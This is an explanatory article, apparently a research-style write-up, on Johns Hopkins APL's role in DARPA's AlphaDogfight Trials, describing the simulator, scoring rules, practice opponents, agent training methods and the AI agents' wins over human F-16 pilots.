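# The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in the AlphaDogfight Trials and DARPA's Air Combat Evolution Program

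## APL's job in the trials and the simulator it built

In the AlphaDogfight Trials, held in 2019 and 2020, AI programs flew simulated fighter jets against each other one-on-one. The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) sponsored the competition. Eight teams entered. One came from Georgia Tech Research Institute, and the other seven came from companies: Lockheed Martin, Heron Systems, SoarTech, Aurora Flight Sciences, PhysicsAI, Perspecta Labs and EpiSci. Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, won the final in August 2020. Its program then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot in all five of their simulated fights, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020).

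The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) ran the AlphaDogfight Trials but did not enter them. Its staff built the simulator in which every program flew, wrote computer-controlled opponents for the teams to practise against, staged the events and evaluated the entrants for DARPA.

APL, in Laurel, Maryland, is a not-for-profit university affiliated research center. The Defense Department establishes such centers within universities to maintain long-term access to essential engineering and research skills, and APL describes its scientists and engineers as technical advisers to the government. In fiscal year 2024, federal agencies committed $1.29 billion to APL for research and development, more than half of the $2.18 billion committed to all such centers, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federal obligations to University Affiliated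 Research Centers for research and experimental development*. The Defense Department supplied $834 million of APL's share and NASA $424 million. APL did not compete in the trials because of the job DARPA gave it, not because of its institutional status, since Georgia Tech Research Institute, one of the eight competitors, is also a university affiliated research center.

### Why DARPA began with dogfights

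A dogfight is a close-range fight between aircraft whose pilots can see each other. Each pilot tries to point the aircraft's nose at the opponent while staying out of the opponent's line of fire. Pilots learn standard turns and counter-turns called basic fighter maneuvers.

DARPA expected dogfights to be rare in future wars, according to its program announcement, *Training AI to Win a Dogfight* (2019), but chose the dogfight partly because it makes a good test problem. An aircraft in a hard turn behaves in a highly nonlinear way, but the fight has a clear objective and a measurable outcome, and the aircraft's physical limits restrict what either side can do. DARPA also wanted AI to go through the same test as new fighter pilots before anyone asked pilots to rely on it for more. New fighter pilots start on air combat maneuvers as soon as they can take off, navigate and land, and the fighter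 community treats these exercises as a test of a pilot's performance and of other people's trust in that pilot.

That second reason rests on a guess that pilots who watch a machine fight well at close range will become more willing to hand it other tasks. The trials could test whether the machine fought well, but DARPA left measuring pilots' trust to Air Combat Evolution (ACE), the larger program that the trials led into.

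ACE uses dogfighting as its first challenge. According to the program page for DARPA's *ACE*, the program aims to measure, calibrate, increase and predict human trust in combat autonomy. Calibrating trust means matching it to what the system can do, since a pilot can trust a system too much as well as too little. In the long term, the pilot would act as a mission commander, directing a number of cheaper uncrewed aircraft from the cockpit while software handles the split-second maneuvering.

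When DARPA (2019) named the eight teams, it described the trials as related to ACE but not formally part of it, though later accounts sometimes suggest a closer link. Companies did not have to fly in the trials to bid for ACE work later. The trials offered no prize money, but the teams could show their work to possible military customers, and the winner got to fight a human pilot, which the program manager, Dan Javorsek, called the "grand prize".

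Four APL staff members later set out what the trials were supposed to find out. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), in *AlphaDogfight Trials*, list three questions:

- Is it possible to teach an AI algorithm to fight within visual range?
- Can DARPA draw in a diverse set of companies, including some that are not traditional defense contractors?
- Can a new kind of program structure speed up the development of AI technology?

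One of these is about flying, and the other two are about how the Pentagon finds and pays for research. Those two explain much of why the trials were a public tournament with a common simulator rather than a conventional contract, under which each company would have delivered a finished product at the end.

### The trials coordination team

APL's formal title was trials coordination team. It helped DARPA write the call for proposals and advised the DARPA staff who judged the submissions, though DARPA made the selection. Once the eight teams were in place, APL became the main channel of communication between them and the agency.

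APL also planned and ran the events. The first trial took place at APL on November 19–21, 2019, and the second on January 28–30, 2020, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Final Event Moved to August* (2020). DARPA's report on the final puts the first trial in October, which appears to be a mistake. The final was planned for Las Vegas in the spring, but because of the pandemic, APL added a remote round in May, in which the teams' agents competed against each other, and broadcast the final from its own building on August 18–20. It also hosted scrimmages between events.

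In the first two trials, the teams flew only against opponents that APL had written, and APL also supplied the flight physics and the scoring. There was nothing improper in this, since a common test needs a single author. APL, which designed and ran the trials, also produced the fullest public account of how well they went, the article by DeMay and colleagues.

Christopher DeMay, who managed APL's part in ACE, said in a Johns Hopkins APL press release before the final that DARPA chose the laboratory because the job required a range of technical skills and because DARPA was confident that APL could meet "an incredibly ambitious schedule". The first trial opened fifty days after the kickoff on September 30, 2019. To meet that schedule, APL used as much existing open-source software as it could and wrote the connecting parts itself.

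### How the simulator fits together

APL built its simulator on JSBSim, an open-source flight dynamics model. Such a model uses an aircraft's current motion and control positions to calculate the forces on it and where it will be a moment later. JSBSim does this in six degrees of freedom, three for position and three for rotation. Its developers originally wrote it for FlightGear, a free flight simulator. According to the JSBSim documentation (2017), users describe each aircraft in a separate XML file, so they don't need to write and compile new code for it.

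That design suits a change of aircraft like the one made during the trials. DARPA first specified the public, unclassified FlightGear model of the F-15C, and the teams flew an F-15 in the first trial. They switched to an F-16 for the second. DARPA said the change was meant to bring the trials closer to ACE and to show that the approach would carry over to a different aircraft.

In this setting, an agent is a program that reads the state of the fight and issues the aircraft's control commands. Programmers can write its rules by hand or train it by reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error. This training needs rewards as well as simulated physics. After each action, the simulator returns the new situation and a numerical reward or penalty, and the agent adjusts. Over many repetitions, it arrives at a policy, a mapping from situations to actions, that collects as much total reward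 as it can find. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) reports that one training run by the Lockheed Martin team consisted of tens of thousands of fights.

Researchers who do this kind of training mostly follow the OpenAI Gym convention, which defines how a simulated environment accepts an action and returns an observation and a reward. An open-source package, Gym-JSBSim, already wrapped JSBSim in that form. It came out of a September 2018 University of Bath technical report, *Autonomous control of simulated fixed wing aircraft*. Its agents only had to hold a single aircraft at a set heading and altitude. They learned to do so but did less well when the task required a turn.

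APL extended this package from one aircraft to several, which made a dogfight possible. In the finished simulator, the Gym-JSBSim layer runs the flight model for both aircraft, calculates the other quantities a dogfight requires, and passes the results on for display. Agents plug into a second layer above it, the autonomy framework, so each team had to supply only its agent. The framework fixed only the inputs and outputs, so very different programs could compete on equal terms. The proposals had ranged from hand-written rules to systems that learned everything from data.

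The simulator could also run faster than real time, which DeMay and colleagues give as one reason reinforcement learning suited the problem. But Pope and colleagues, who competed in the trials, found JSBSim so computationally demanding that a rented machine with 64 processors could run only 21 simulated fights at once, and parts of their agent took up to a month to train.

A separate display program, the ACE viewer, showed the fights to spectators and the teams. It drew both aircraft over a three-dimensional map, with trails showing where they had been and cones showing where each could do damage. Around the map it displayed the elapsed time, each aircraft's remaining health, the commands the agent had sent and how the flight controls responded. APL modelled the viewer on the displays that instructors at Nellis Air Force Base and Naval Air Station Fallon use to review training flights with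 pilots. This suited a contest meant to win over pilots, because they could judge an agent's flying in a format they already knew.

### What an agent receives and what it sends

An agent received nearly complete data on its own aircraft: position, velocity and acceleration; attitude (pitch, roll and heading) and how fast it was changing; the angles at which the air met the wings and fuselage; and fuel, thrust, control-surface positions and health. It also received the opponent's position, velocity, attitude, rate of attitude change and health.

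All of these values were exact. The simulator modelled no sensor noise, so an agent never had to estimate the other aircraft's position or search for an aircraft it had lost, as a pilot or a radar must. Pope and colleagues call the environment high-fidelity. That description fits the flight physics, which were more realistic than those of the simplified simulators in much earlier research on automated air combat, but it does not fit the sensing.

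In return the agent sent four numbers, which set the aileron, which rolls the aircraft; the elevator, which pitches the nose up or down; the rudder, which swings it left or right; and the throttle. Each number could take any value within a range, and all four went into the F-16's flight control system much as a human pilot's stick, pedal and throttle movements would. The agent had to build every turn or climb from these four controls, whereas agents in many earlier studies chose from a menu of ready-made maneuvers.

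It did so 50 times per simulated second, or up to 15,000 times in a fight that ran to the time limit. The Lockheed Martin team ran identical copies of its agent on two types of graphics processor and got outputs that differed by about one part in a million, probably because the chips round numbers differently. These differences added up over a fight and sometimes turned a win into a loss. In response, the team cut the agent's inputs to six decimal places and its commands to two. The result of a single close fight could therefore depend on factors unrelated to tactics.

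### The rules of the fight

Each aircraft had a weapons engagement zone, an invisible, narrow cone extending forward from its nose, in place of simulated bullets. An opponent lost health for as long as it stayed inside the zone. The zone began 500 ft ahead of the aircraft and ended at 3,000 ft. The cone had an aperture of 2°, which made it about 17 ft across at its near end and about 105 ft across at its far end.

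How fast the opponent lost health depended on the distance *d* between the two aircraft, in feet:

damage per second = (3000 − *d*) / 2500, for *d* from 500 to 3,000

Outside that range the damage was zero. The formula gives (3000 − 500) / 2500 = 1.0 per second at 500 ft, 0.5 at 1,750 ft (the middle of the zone), and 0.1 at 2,750 ft. If an undamaged aircraft has a health of 1, an agent that holds its aim needs one second to destroy it from 500 ft and ten seconds from 2,750 ft. An agent that moved closer than 500 ft went from the highest damage rate to zero.

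Distance is the only part of the geometry in the formula. At a given distance, an attacker did damage at the same rate from behind the opponent's tail, where pilots traditionally want to be, as from head-on. Suppose two jets fly straight at each other with a closing speed of 1,000 ft per second, and one keeps the other in its cone the whole way. The distance shrinks from 3,000 ft to 500 ft in 2.5 seconds, during which the average rate of damage is 0.5, for a total of 1.25. On the same assumption about health, that single pass ends the fight. It is also risky, because the opponent can do the same at the same time, in which case the jet with the steadier aim wins. Two of the three specialised policies inside Lockheed Martin's agent learned to attack from every side, including head-on.

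An agent won when its opponent's health reached zero, either through damage or because the opponent dropped below an artificial floor at 1,000 ft, which pilots call a hard deck. An agent could therefore win by drawing its opponent too low. If neither aircraft had lost after 300 seconds, the fight was a draw.

The simulator's built-in reward was based on the damage an agent dealt, with no credit for smooth flying or getting into a good position. Pope and colleagues point out that this is a serious difficulty for an untrained agent, because if it steers more or less at random it may never catch an opponent in a 2° cone, and if it never scores it has nothing to learn from. APL and the teams each had to find ways around this when they trained their agents.

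### A cockpit for the human pilot

The human pilot could not take in a list of numbers 50 times a second, so APL built a virtual-reality cockpit for the last match. The pilot wore a headset and could look around to follow the opponent, as in a real aircraft. DeMay and colleagues write that the system was meant to give the pilot information matching the agent's.

Much of the information appeared on a version of the fighter pilot's usual heads-up display, with airspeed, altitude, heading and angle of attack. The headset also showed aids specific to the simulation to help the pilot keep track of the opponent. The pilot could see health bars, the distance to the opponent, the two aircraft's closing speed and an enlarged stick figure of the enemy aircraft. An icon pointed towards the opponent when it went out of view, and the view flashed red when the pilot was taking damage. Current and former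 pilots tried successive versions and helped APL decide what to show and how.

Even with these aids, the pilot's information only approximately matched the agent's. The agent received every value directly and all at once, while the pilot had to read a display and move a stick. The pilot also couldn't feel the load of a hard turn, which in a jet presses a pilot into the seat, and saw it only as a number on the display.

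## The opponents APL built and how it trained them

APL released its practice opponents to the eight teams before the first trial and kept improving them during the competition. It also used them to test its simulator and set a baseline for judging the entrants. DeMay and colleagues describe four levels of opponent and name one agent at each.

| Opponent | How it flies | What APL meant it to simulate |
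|---|---|---|
| Zombie | Straight and level at a fixed speed | A cruise missile |
| Rosie | Makes small changes of altitude and speed at set times | One-circle flow, in which two jets pass and then turn back nose to nose |
| BUD FSM | Recognises the state of the fight and picks a scripted response | A novice pilot |
| AlphaMav0 | Follows a policy learned by self-play | An expert pilot |

The last column shows how APL intended each opponent to fly. DeMay and colleagues do not report testing whether BUD FSM flies like a novice or AlphaMav0 like an expert.

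APL wrote agents like Zombie to check that commands reached the simulated aircraft at the right rate, so these agents don't react to the other aircraft. A target that never turns could still be useful to a team whose own agent could barely fly. Ben Bell, who co-led Heron Systems' project, said that a week before the first trial the company had agents that "were not very good at flying at all" (quoted in Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation*, 2020).

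### Opponents that follow rules

Rosie belongs to a group that APL calls basic agents. They share a controller that lets a programmer ask for an altitude or a heading instead of specifying every movement of the stick. It is a proportional-integral-derivative controller, a standard type that corrects an error according to its present size, how much of it has built up over time and how fast it is changing. APL's version has three loops:

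- The outer loop compares the two aircraft's positions, speeds and headings, and works out a speed and a change of heading that will bring the agent to its target.
- The middle loop holds the desired heading, altitude and speed. These values can come from the outer loop, or the agent's own logic can override them.
- The inner loop converts the desired values into stick and throttle commands.

For the outer loop, APL's programmers divided the possible situations into a handful of cases by distance and angle, gave each case a fixed command, and adjusted the commands by hand until they worked acceptably. For example, if the target is ten or more miles away and the relative angle is under 60°, the agent flies straight at it at full speed. Ten miles is more than 17 times the range of the simulated weapon, so this rule only closes the distance before the fight.

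BUD FSM adds a layer of tactics. FSM stands for finite-state machine, a program that is always in one of a small number of states and moves between them by fixed rules. The agent chooses a strategy based on the state of the fight and carries it out through the same controller. If a scripted agent detects an opponent closing in from behind, it can choose a strategy called "flare" and slow down sharply, so that the pursuer flies past and may end up in front of it. But braking leaves the defender with less speed, which it may need for its next turn, and an opponent that has met the same script many times can learn to expect the maneuver.

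### Self-play in the Coliseum

AlphaMav0 learned to fight by self-play, training against copies of itself. APL trained it in the Coliseum, a framework the laboratory had begun developing before the trials. In 2018 a team in APL's Force Projection Sector started Athena Inspired, an internal research project to train agents for both symmetric games, where the two sides have the same abilities and goals, and asymmetric ones. This earlier work probably helped APL produce a learning opponent on the trials' short schedule.

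Training in the Coliseum repeats the following steps:

1. The Coliseum keeps a store of past versions of the agent, frozen so that they no longer learn.
2. The newest version fights opponents from the store. The Coliseum picks them at random but favours the more skilled ones, so weak opponents still turn up occasionally.
3. At intervals, the Coliseum calculates how often the new version is winning.
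4. If the win ratio reaches a set target, the Coliseum copies the new version into the store and makes the training task one step more like the real dogfight.
5. Training continues under a new version number, with the copy now among the possible opponents.

DeMay and colleagues do not give the target win ratio, the number of versions or the name of the learning algorithm, so other researchers could copy the design but not reproduce the agent.

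The store of old versions guards against a known weakness of self-play. If an agent trains only against its latest version, it may learn to beat that version while forgetting how to beat earlier ones. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) traces the problem to the assumption that winning is transitive, meaning that if C beats B and B beats A, then C beats A. Rock-paper-scissors breaks this assumption, and a player who always switches to whatever beats the last move just cycles through the same three moves. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) cites the same problem in the video game StarCraft II, where researchers addressed it by making agents play against all previous players in their league.

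Dogfighting probably has some of this rock-paper-scissors character. When Pope and colleagues tested the specialised policies inside Lockheed Martin's agent, none was best everywhere. Their aggressive policy did better from head-to-head starting positions, and a policy that tried to get behind the opponent did better from neutral ones. That is weaker than a full cycle, but it is enough to make a varied set of opponents worthwhile.

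### How Elo ratings work

To decide which stored opponents are more skilled, the Coliseum uses Elo ratings, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for chess players. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other, with a win counting as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. In the standard modern formula, the expected score of player A against player B is

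E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024) works through a game between players rated 1950 and 1750. For the stronger player the exponent is −200/400 = −0.5, and 10^−0.5 is about 0.316, so the expected score is 1/1.316, or about 0.76. Over 100 games, the stronger player should score about 76 points.

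After each game, both ratings change in proportion to the surprise:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

K is a constant that sets how fast ratings change. If K is 32, a common choice, the stronger player gains about 8 points for a win and loses about 24 for a defeat. APL has not published its exact variant, and DeMay and colleagues give no value for K. They describe results as samples from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) around an agent's skill, which is closer to Elo's original version than to the formula above.

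Elo ratings only compare players within one pool. A late version of AlphaMav0 could have a very high rating because it beat its own predecessors, but that rating wouldn't predict how it would do against Heron's agent or a human pilot. Elo also puts every player on a single scale, so it can't represent a rock-paper-scissors cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) adds that near-identical copies of an agent can distort the ratings. The Coliseum's store might well contain such copies, since each version develops from the one before. These problems should have a limited effect, though, because the Coliseum uses Elo to choose practice opponents and the win ratio to decide when an agent is ready for promotion.

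### Two ways to make up for a rare reward

Self-play supplies opponents, but an untrained agent still almost never earns the simulator's reward. If an aircraft's nose points in a random direction, the chance that the opponent lies within the 2° cone is about one in 13,000, before allowing for distance. A score at the end of a fight also doesn't show which of the thousands of earlier commands helped.

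DeMay and colleagues describe two remedies. Reward shaping gives the agent extra rewards along the way for behavior experts consider good, such as pointing towards the opponent. Curriculum learning keeps the real goal but starts with an easier version of the task and makes it harder in stages. APL combined a curriculum with self-play and argued that a well-designed curriculum can make reward shaping unnecessary.

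Lockheed Martin relied heavily on shaping. Its agent, PHANG-MAN, had three specialised policies and a fourth that chose among them ten times per simulated second. One policy tried to reach the "control zone", an area behind the opponent's tail from which the opponent cannot dislodge an attacker. The other two concentrated on shooting, one more aggressively than the other. Each had its own reward, with separate terms for aim, distance, hits and altitude. The aiming term in the two shooting policies was

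−(θ/180)^(4/9)

where θ is the angle in degrees between the aircraft's nose and the opponent. It runs from −1 when the agent points directly away to 0 when its aim is perfect, so even a hopeless beginner gets some feedback at every step. The exponent makes precision more valuable near the target: improving the aim from 18° to 9° is worth about four times as much as improving it from 180° to 171°. Fighter pilots helped design the control-zone reward, and experts watched recordings of the policies' flying while the team revised the rewards.

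This approach adds expert knowledge quickly, but DeMay and colleagues warn that it can encourage unintended behaviour. It can also keep an agent from finding the best policy, because the developer has already specified part of the answer. Something similar happened to Lockheed Martin in the final against Heron. Within about 800 ft of its opponent, Lockheed's PHANG-MAN tended to stop attacking and position itself for the next pass, while Heron's agent kept attacking head-on.

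Pope and colleagues suspect that the agent's training taught it to give up a nearly finished kill for a better position. Practice fights that began in a firing position ended so quickly that the shooting policies had little to learn from, so the team gave both aircraft ten times the normal health. The team also left the opponent's health out of the information the agent used.

The published reward formula may be another cause. It phased out the reward for a hit at close range, so a hit at 800 ft earned less than 2% of the full value, while the penalty for taking a hit was still close to full strength. Under the trials' rules, however, a hit did more damage at 800 ft than at any greater distance. An agent that followed the shaped reward therefore had good reason to break off at close range, even though the trials' scoring favoured pressing on.

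A curriculum also has drawbacks. Someone has to design a series of easier tasks that lead to the real one, and an agent can learn habits in the easy stages that don't carry over. APL's description of AlphaMav0 as developed "without human input" is a little too strong, because people chose the stages of its training, even though nobody showed it how to fly a maneuver. DeMay and colleagues do not say what those stages were or compare the agent with one trained without them.

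APL researchers did publish such a comparison for a different game and a separate training framework. In *The AI Arena*, Staley, Rivera and Llorens (2021) trained teams of five simulated tanks to fight while avoiding safety violations. In one run they raised the penalty for violations from 0 to 0.3 in increments of 0.05 over 4 million training steps, and in the other they set it at 0.3 from the start. The gradual run did better than the other, which levelled off at a combined score just below zero. This supports APL's preference only weakly, because a tank battle is a very different problem and the experiment made the penalty harsher instead of starting with easier fights.

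The two remedies are easy to combine. Lockheed Martin also used a curriculum, starting its agents against easy scripted opponents and adding tougher ones once the agents won more fights than they lost. It eventually used thirty opponents in addition to self-play. The Coliseum chose opponents by their overall rating, but Lockheed Martin chose them by the agent's last 100 results against each one, so that the agent spent more time on those it struggled against. Lockheed Martin kept each opponent's chance of selection between 0.2% and 11.7%. Greco (2026), by contrast, used frozen opponents without a curriculum to train agents for simulated F-16 dogfights in JSBSim.

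### How the competitors used APL's opponents

According to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials Competition, Final Round* (2020), the first trial was an exhibition in which teams could try their agents against APL's, and ranking began with the second. APL supplied a more capable opponent for the second trial. Doing well against APL's agents therefore became a goal in itself.

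Lockheed Martin built its testing around that goal. Because the events began with fights against APL's scripted agents, the team made a benchmark of five opponents and had each candidate fight each one 25 times, for 125 fights. The starting positions ranged from defensive to offensive and closely resembled those of earlier trials. Pope and colleagues do not list the five opponents.

They do show how one agent's results against BUD FSM changed over a long training run. The team kept separate records like this for each opponent because an overall win rate could hide a particular weakness. For instance, if one opponent often drew the agent below the altitude floor, the team knew it needed a policy with better low-altitude tactics.

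The team used different opponents to choose its final entry. Each of 13 versions of PHANG-MAN fought 100 times against each of three Lockheed Martin agents, chosen because they resembled earlier versions of rival teams' entries. The version the team submitted won 191 of its 300 fights and lost 57. The team seems by then to have been more worried about the other competitors than about APL's scripts.

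On the first day of the final, all eight teams fought five of APL's agents (Janes, 2020), and the results counted towards the scores that decided which four teams advanced. APL said afterwards that its agents "gave teams a run", but it published no scores.

There are no published results for AlphaMav0 against any of the entrants. DeMay and colleagues give none, and Pope and colleagues never mention the agent by name. The figures may be in APL's 2020 final report to DARPA, which is marked For Official Use Only. Without them, nobody outside the program can tell whether APL's most advanced opponent challenged the best teams, or how much better it was than BUD FSM.

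## The contest and what the 5–0 result measured

The agents in the August 2020 final flew far better than those at the first trial. Early agents repeatedly crashed into the ground, according to the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom. DeMay and colleagues write that by the second trial in January 2020, four months after the kickoff, the leading teams' flying resembled basic fighter maneuvers. After the remote round robin in May, the teams held another scrimmage in July, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Go Virtual for Final Event* (2020).

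The final took three days. On August 18 the eight teams flew against five APL agents, some of which behaved like fighters and others like heavy bombers, according to The War Zone's *AI Claims “Flawless Victory” Going Undefeated In Digital Dogfight With Human Fighter* (2020). On August 19 each team fought every other team 20 times, with starting positions ranging from offensive to defensive. The four teams with the highest total scores advanced to a knockout on August 20. Each knockout match was 20 fights from neutral starts, in which neither aircraft begins with an advantage.

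| Match on August 20 | Kills |
|---|---|
| Semifinal: Lockheed Martin v. PhysicsAI | 13–2 |
| Semifinal: Heron Systems v. Aurora Flight Sciences | 17–2 |
| Final: Heron Systems v. Lockheed Martin | 16–4 |

The semifinal scores add up to less than 20, so not every fight produced a kill. The Center for Public Integrity counted 213 kills and 16 deaths for Heron's agent against all its computer opponents.

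The last match was closer than its 16–4 score makes it look. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air-to-Air Combat*, report that Lockheed Martin's agent was usually shot down in the first head-on exchange, but Heron's aircraft often survived with little health left. Lockheed's agent landed 7% more shots, but from farther away, so each did less damage. When it survived the first exchange, it generally got into the better position.

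Heron's win may have depended on the date of the final. Brett Darcey, a Heron vice president, said in Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020) that the company was well ahead in April, when the final was originally due. During the pandemic delay, its agent stopped improving and the other semifinalists caught up. Heron pulled away again only near the end, and Darcey did not know whether it would have won in June or July.

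### How Heron trained its agent

Heron called its agent Falco. Most public information about its training comes from interviews, so the account is much less complete than Lockheed Martin's.

The team started with soft actor-critic, a learning algorithm that Lockheed Martin also used. When progress stalled in about February or March 2020, Heron switched to proximal policy optimization, which limits how far a single update can change the agent's policy. Darcey described the reward as simple. It depended mainly on the angle between the aircraft's nose and the opponent and on the distance between the two aircraft.

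Falco trained in a competitive league similar to the one DeepMind used for AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program. Ben Bell, Heron's lead machine-learning engineer, said the league had 100 unique agents, according to Tech Monitor. The Decoder reports that the agents had different goals, neural network designs and control options. APL's Coliseum stored successive versions of one agent, which probably gave the learner a narrower range of opponents than Falco had.

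Darcey put the finished agent's experience at 31 years of flight time, but other figures from Heron give less than 13 years. Training took about four billion steps, and Darcey thought each step was a tenth of a second. The larger figure may include the training of earlier agents, or the steps may have been longer.

Falco also handled the aircraft differently from its rivals. The simulator accepted 50 commands per second, but Bell said in a YouTube Q&A that Falco changed its commands only about ten times per second (Aviation Today, 2020). This made its flying smoother, and Bell thought it also made its aim more certain, because an agent with limited control has to line up a path that will keep the opponent in its sights for the next few seconds. The team worked on handling before tactics, reasoning that good tactics are useless to an agent that can't carry them out.

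Darcey told Host, in *Heron Systems turns focus to small UAVs after DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials win*, that Heron won because it used reinforcement learning for everything from the controls to the tactics, while others used expert systems or hybrids. This may explain some of Heron's wins, but it only weakly explains the win over Lockheed Martin, whose four policies also all came from reinforcement learning. The two agents differed in their algorithm, reward, training opponents and control rate. Nobody has published an experiment that varies these one at a time, so the match can't show which of them mattered.

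### Two matches against human pilots

The human pilot in the main event, call sign "Banger", flew for the District of Columbia Air National Guard. He had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had recently graduated from the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. He had also watched Heron's earlier fights. Justin Mock, a fighter pilot who commentated for DARPA, expected a close contest.

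Falco and Banger flew five fights from neutral starts at different altitudes. In the first four, Falco got quick kills at the merge, the point where the aircraft meet and pass. Banger first flew as he was trained to, then tried to adapt to the agent's methods. He survived a little longer each time.

The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020) reports that before the last fight the pilot said, "The standard things that we do as fighter pilots are not working". In that fight he turned hard away from Falco's line of attack, pulling up to 9 G (nine times the force of gravity), and dropped to 13,000 ft to draw the agent towards the ground. For a while Falco could not get its nose low enough to shoot, but it then got behind him and shot him down.

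Each of the five fights lasted less than two minutes, according to *An F-16 pilot took on A.I. in a dogfight. Here’s who won* (Pressman, 2020). A Navy squadron commander who reviewed the fights in The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander’s Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot* counted 15 valid gun attacks by the agent and none by Banger.

Lockheed Martin's agent also beat a graduate of the Weapons Instructor Course 5–0. Pope and colleagues do not name the pilot, who may have been Banger again. They write that their agent attacked head-on and from the side, and exploited the pilot's mistakes.

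In this less famous match, Lockheed's agent also won every fight against a human, even though it had lost clearly to Heron's agent, Falco, and had learned in a different way. Some peculiarity of Falco is therefore unlikely to fully explain its 5–0 win. Both agents had precise control and exact data and fought under the same scoring rules, and any of these could have decided both matches.

### Why head-on attacks paid

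Heron didn't program Falco to attack head-on. Darcey believes the tactic appeared because the agents in the league had become so good at conventional maneuvering that they could rarely get behind each other, and many fights ended in draws. Agents that fired during the first pass won more often, and Heron kept the winners.

The damage formula shows how much such a pass was worth. The figures below are a calculation from the rules, not measurements from the fights. Suppose an agent keeps a perfect aim while the distance *r* to its opponent shrinks from 3,000 ft to 500 ft at a constant closing speed of *v* feet per second. The aircraft take 1/*v* seconds to close each foot, so the total damage is

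∫ (3000 − *r*) / (2500*v*) d*r*, from *r* = 500 to *r* = 3,000, = 1250/*v*

Pope and colleagues confirm that each aircraft started with a health of 1. A perfect pass therefore killed the opponent at any closing speed up to 1,250 ft per second, or about 426 mph for each aircraft. At 1,400 ft per second, or about 477 mph each, the pass lasted 1.8 seconds and did 0.89 damage, leaving the opponent with roughly a tenth of its health.

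An agent that broke off at 800 ft, as Lockheed Martin's tended to do, gave up 23% of the damage it could have done by firing until 500 ft. At a closing speed of 1,200 ft per second, it would have done 0.81 damage instead of 1.04. An opponent that aimed equally well and kept firing to 500 ft would have won with about a fifth of its health left. This simple model ignores the turn at the end, but it matches the narrow wins that Pope and colleagues describe.

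An attack from behind did damage at the same rate as a head-on attack and exposed the attacker to much less danger, but the agent first had to outmaneuver its opponent. From a neutral start, the head-on pass came almost immediately.

### Did exact data decide the match?

John Venable, a former F-16 pilot at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, thought the contest was unfair because of the information the agent received. *Are The Days Of Manned Fighters REALLY Numbered?* (Venable, 2020) divides a dogfight into four steps that pilots learn: observe, orient, decide and act. Software can handle the last two, he argues, but the simulator did the first two for the agent by giving it Banger's exact position and movement. Even the F-35's sensors cannot provide that much information about an aircraft outside the F-35's radar view.

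He compares the match to a training flight in which he fought two other F-16s alone. He would normally have lost, but a radio fault forced his opponents to coordinate on a frequency he could hear. Because they kept announcing their moves, he beat both of them in all five fights.

Darcey conceded that Heron knew its agent would have perfect information, but said the aim was to show that the technology deserved to be taken seriously. That is a fair defence of the event, though it leaves open how Falco would do with worse data. At 500 ft, where hits did the most damage, the scoring cone reached only about 9 ft to either side of its centre line. A sideways sensor error of 10 ft could therefore make an agent miss at that range even if its aim was perfect according to its data. The same error would matter much less at 3,000 ft.

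The agent probably had advantages besides better data. The Navy commander was "pretty confident" that an AI could take a valid missile shot faster than he could, even if it had only the data he now gets in the cockpit. He reasoned that a pilot must track the target, judge the shot and avoid a collision all at once, within about three seconds in a head-on pass. This is one pilot's judgment, but it helps explain Mock's remark, quoted by Breaking Defense, that Falco had "superhuman aiming ability". Falco changed its commands about every tenth of a second, so Air & Space Forces Magazine exaggerates when it credits the agent with adjustments on a "nanosecond level".

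### Attacks that training rules forbid

Pilots in training may not fire their guns head-on or pass within 500 ft of each other. Falco routinely fired head-on and sometimes came within 100 ft of its opponent. Banger said afterwards that pilots build their habits around these rules and that Falco exploited those habits.

One reply is that the rules exist for safety in training and wouldn't bind an enemy. Bell similarly argued in Sandboxx News' *AI WINS FLAWLESS VICTORY AGAINST HUMAN FIGHTER PILOT IN DARPA DOGFIGHT* that a tactic can frighten human pilots and still work. But there is also a combat reason to keep away, because a pilot who destroys an aircraft at very close range may fly into the debris. The published conditions for winning mention damage and the altitude floor but not debris or collisions, so an agent had little incentive to learn caution.

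The agent's tolerance for risk may be a bigger problem. Bell said that it gave equal weight to damaging its opponent and protecting itself, so it would take a neutral merge if it had a 51% chance of a kill. That is sensible in a tournament, but an air force that accepted those odds would lose nearly one aircraft for every one it shot down. Bell said Heron could make the agent more careful. For example, if it weighted its own loss three times as heavily as a kill, it would attack only when it had better than a 75% chance of success, and would pass up many of the attacks that won the trials.

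Dan Javorsek, the DARPA program manager, raised a related worry that the agent might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" that gave it an advantage. But the scoring rules rewarded the head-on attack, which is enough to explain it without a hidden software fault. The fifth fight also suggests that Falco had more than one tactic. When Banger avoided the head-on pass, Falco got behind him and won in a more conventional way. Darcey said it did the same in some of its fights against Lockheed Martin, but only one of the fights against Banger tested whether it could win without the head-on attack.

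### A headset instead of a cockpit

The virtual cockpit hurt Banger in some ways and helped him in others. Bell acknowledged that a headset is a poor substitute for the view from a real aircraft. Justin Lee, an F-35 instructor, told Sandboxx News that the hardest part of a dogfight is perceiving what the opponent is doing. Pilots look for tiny changes in the other aircraft's attitude that signal its next move, and these are probably easier to miss on a display.

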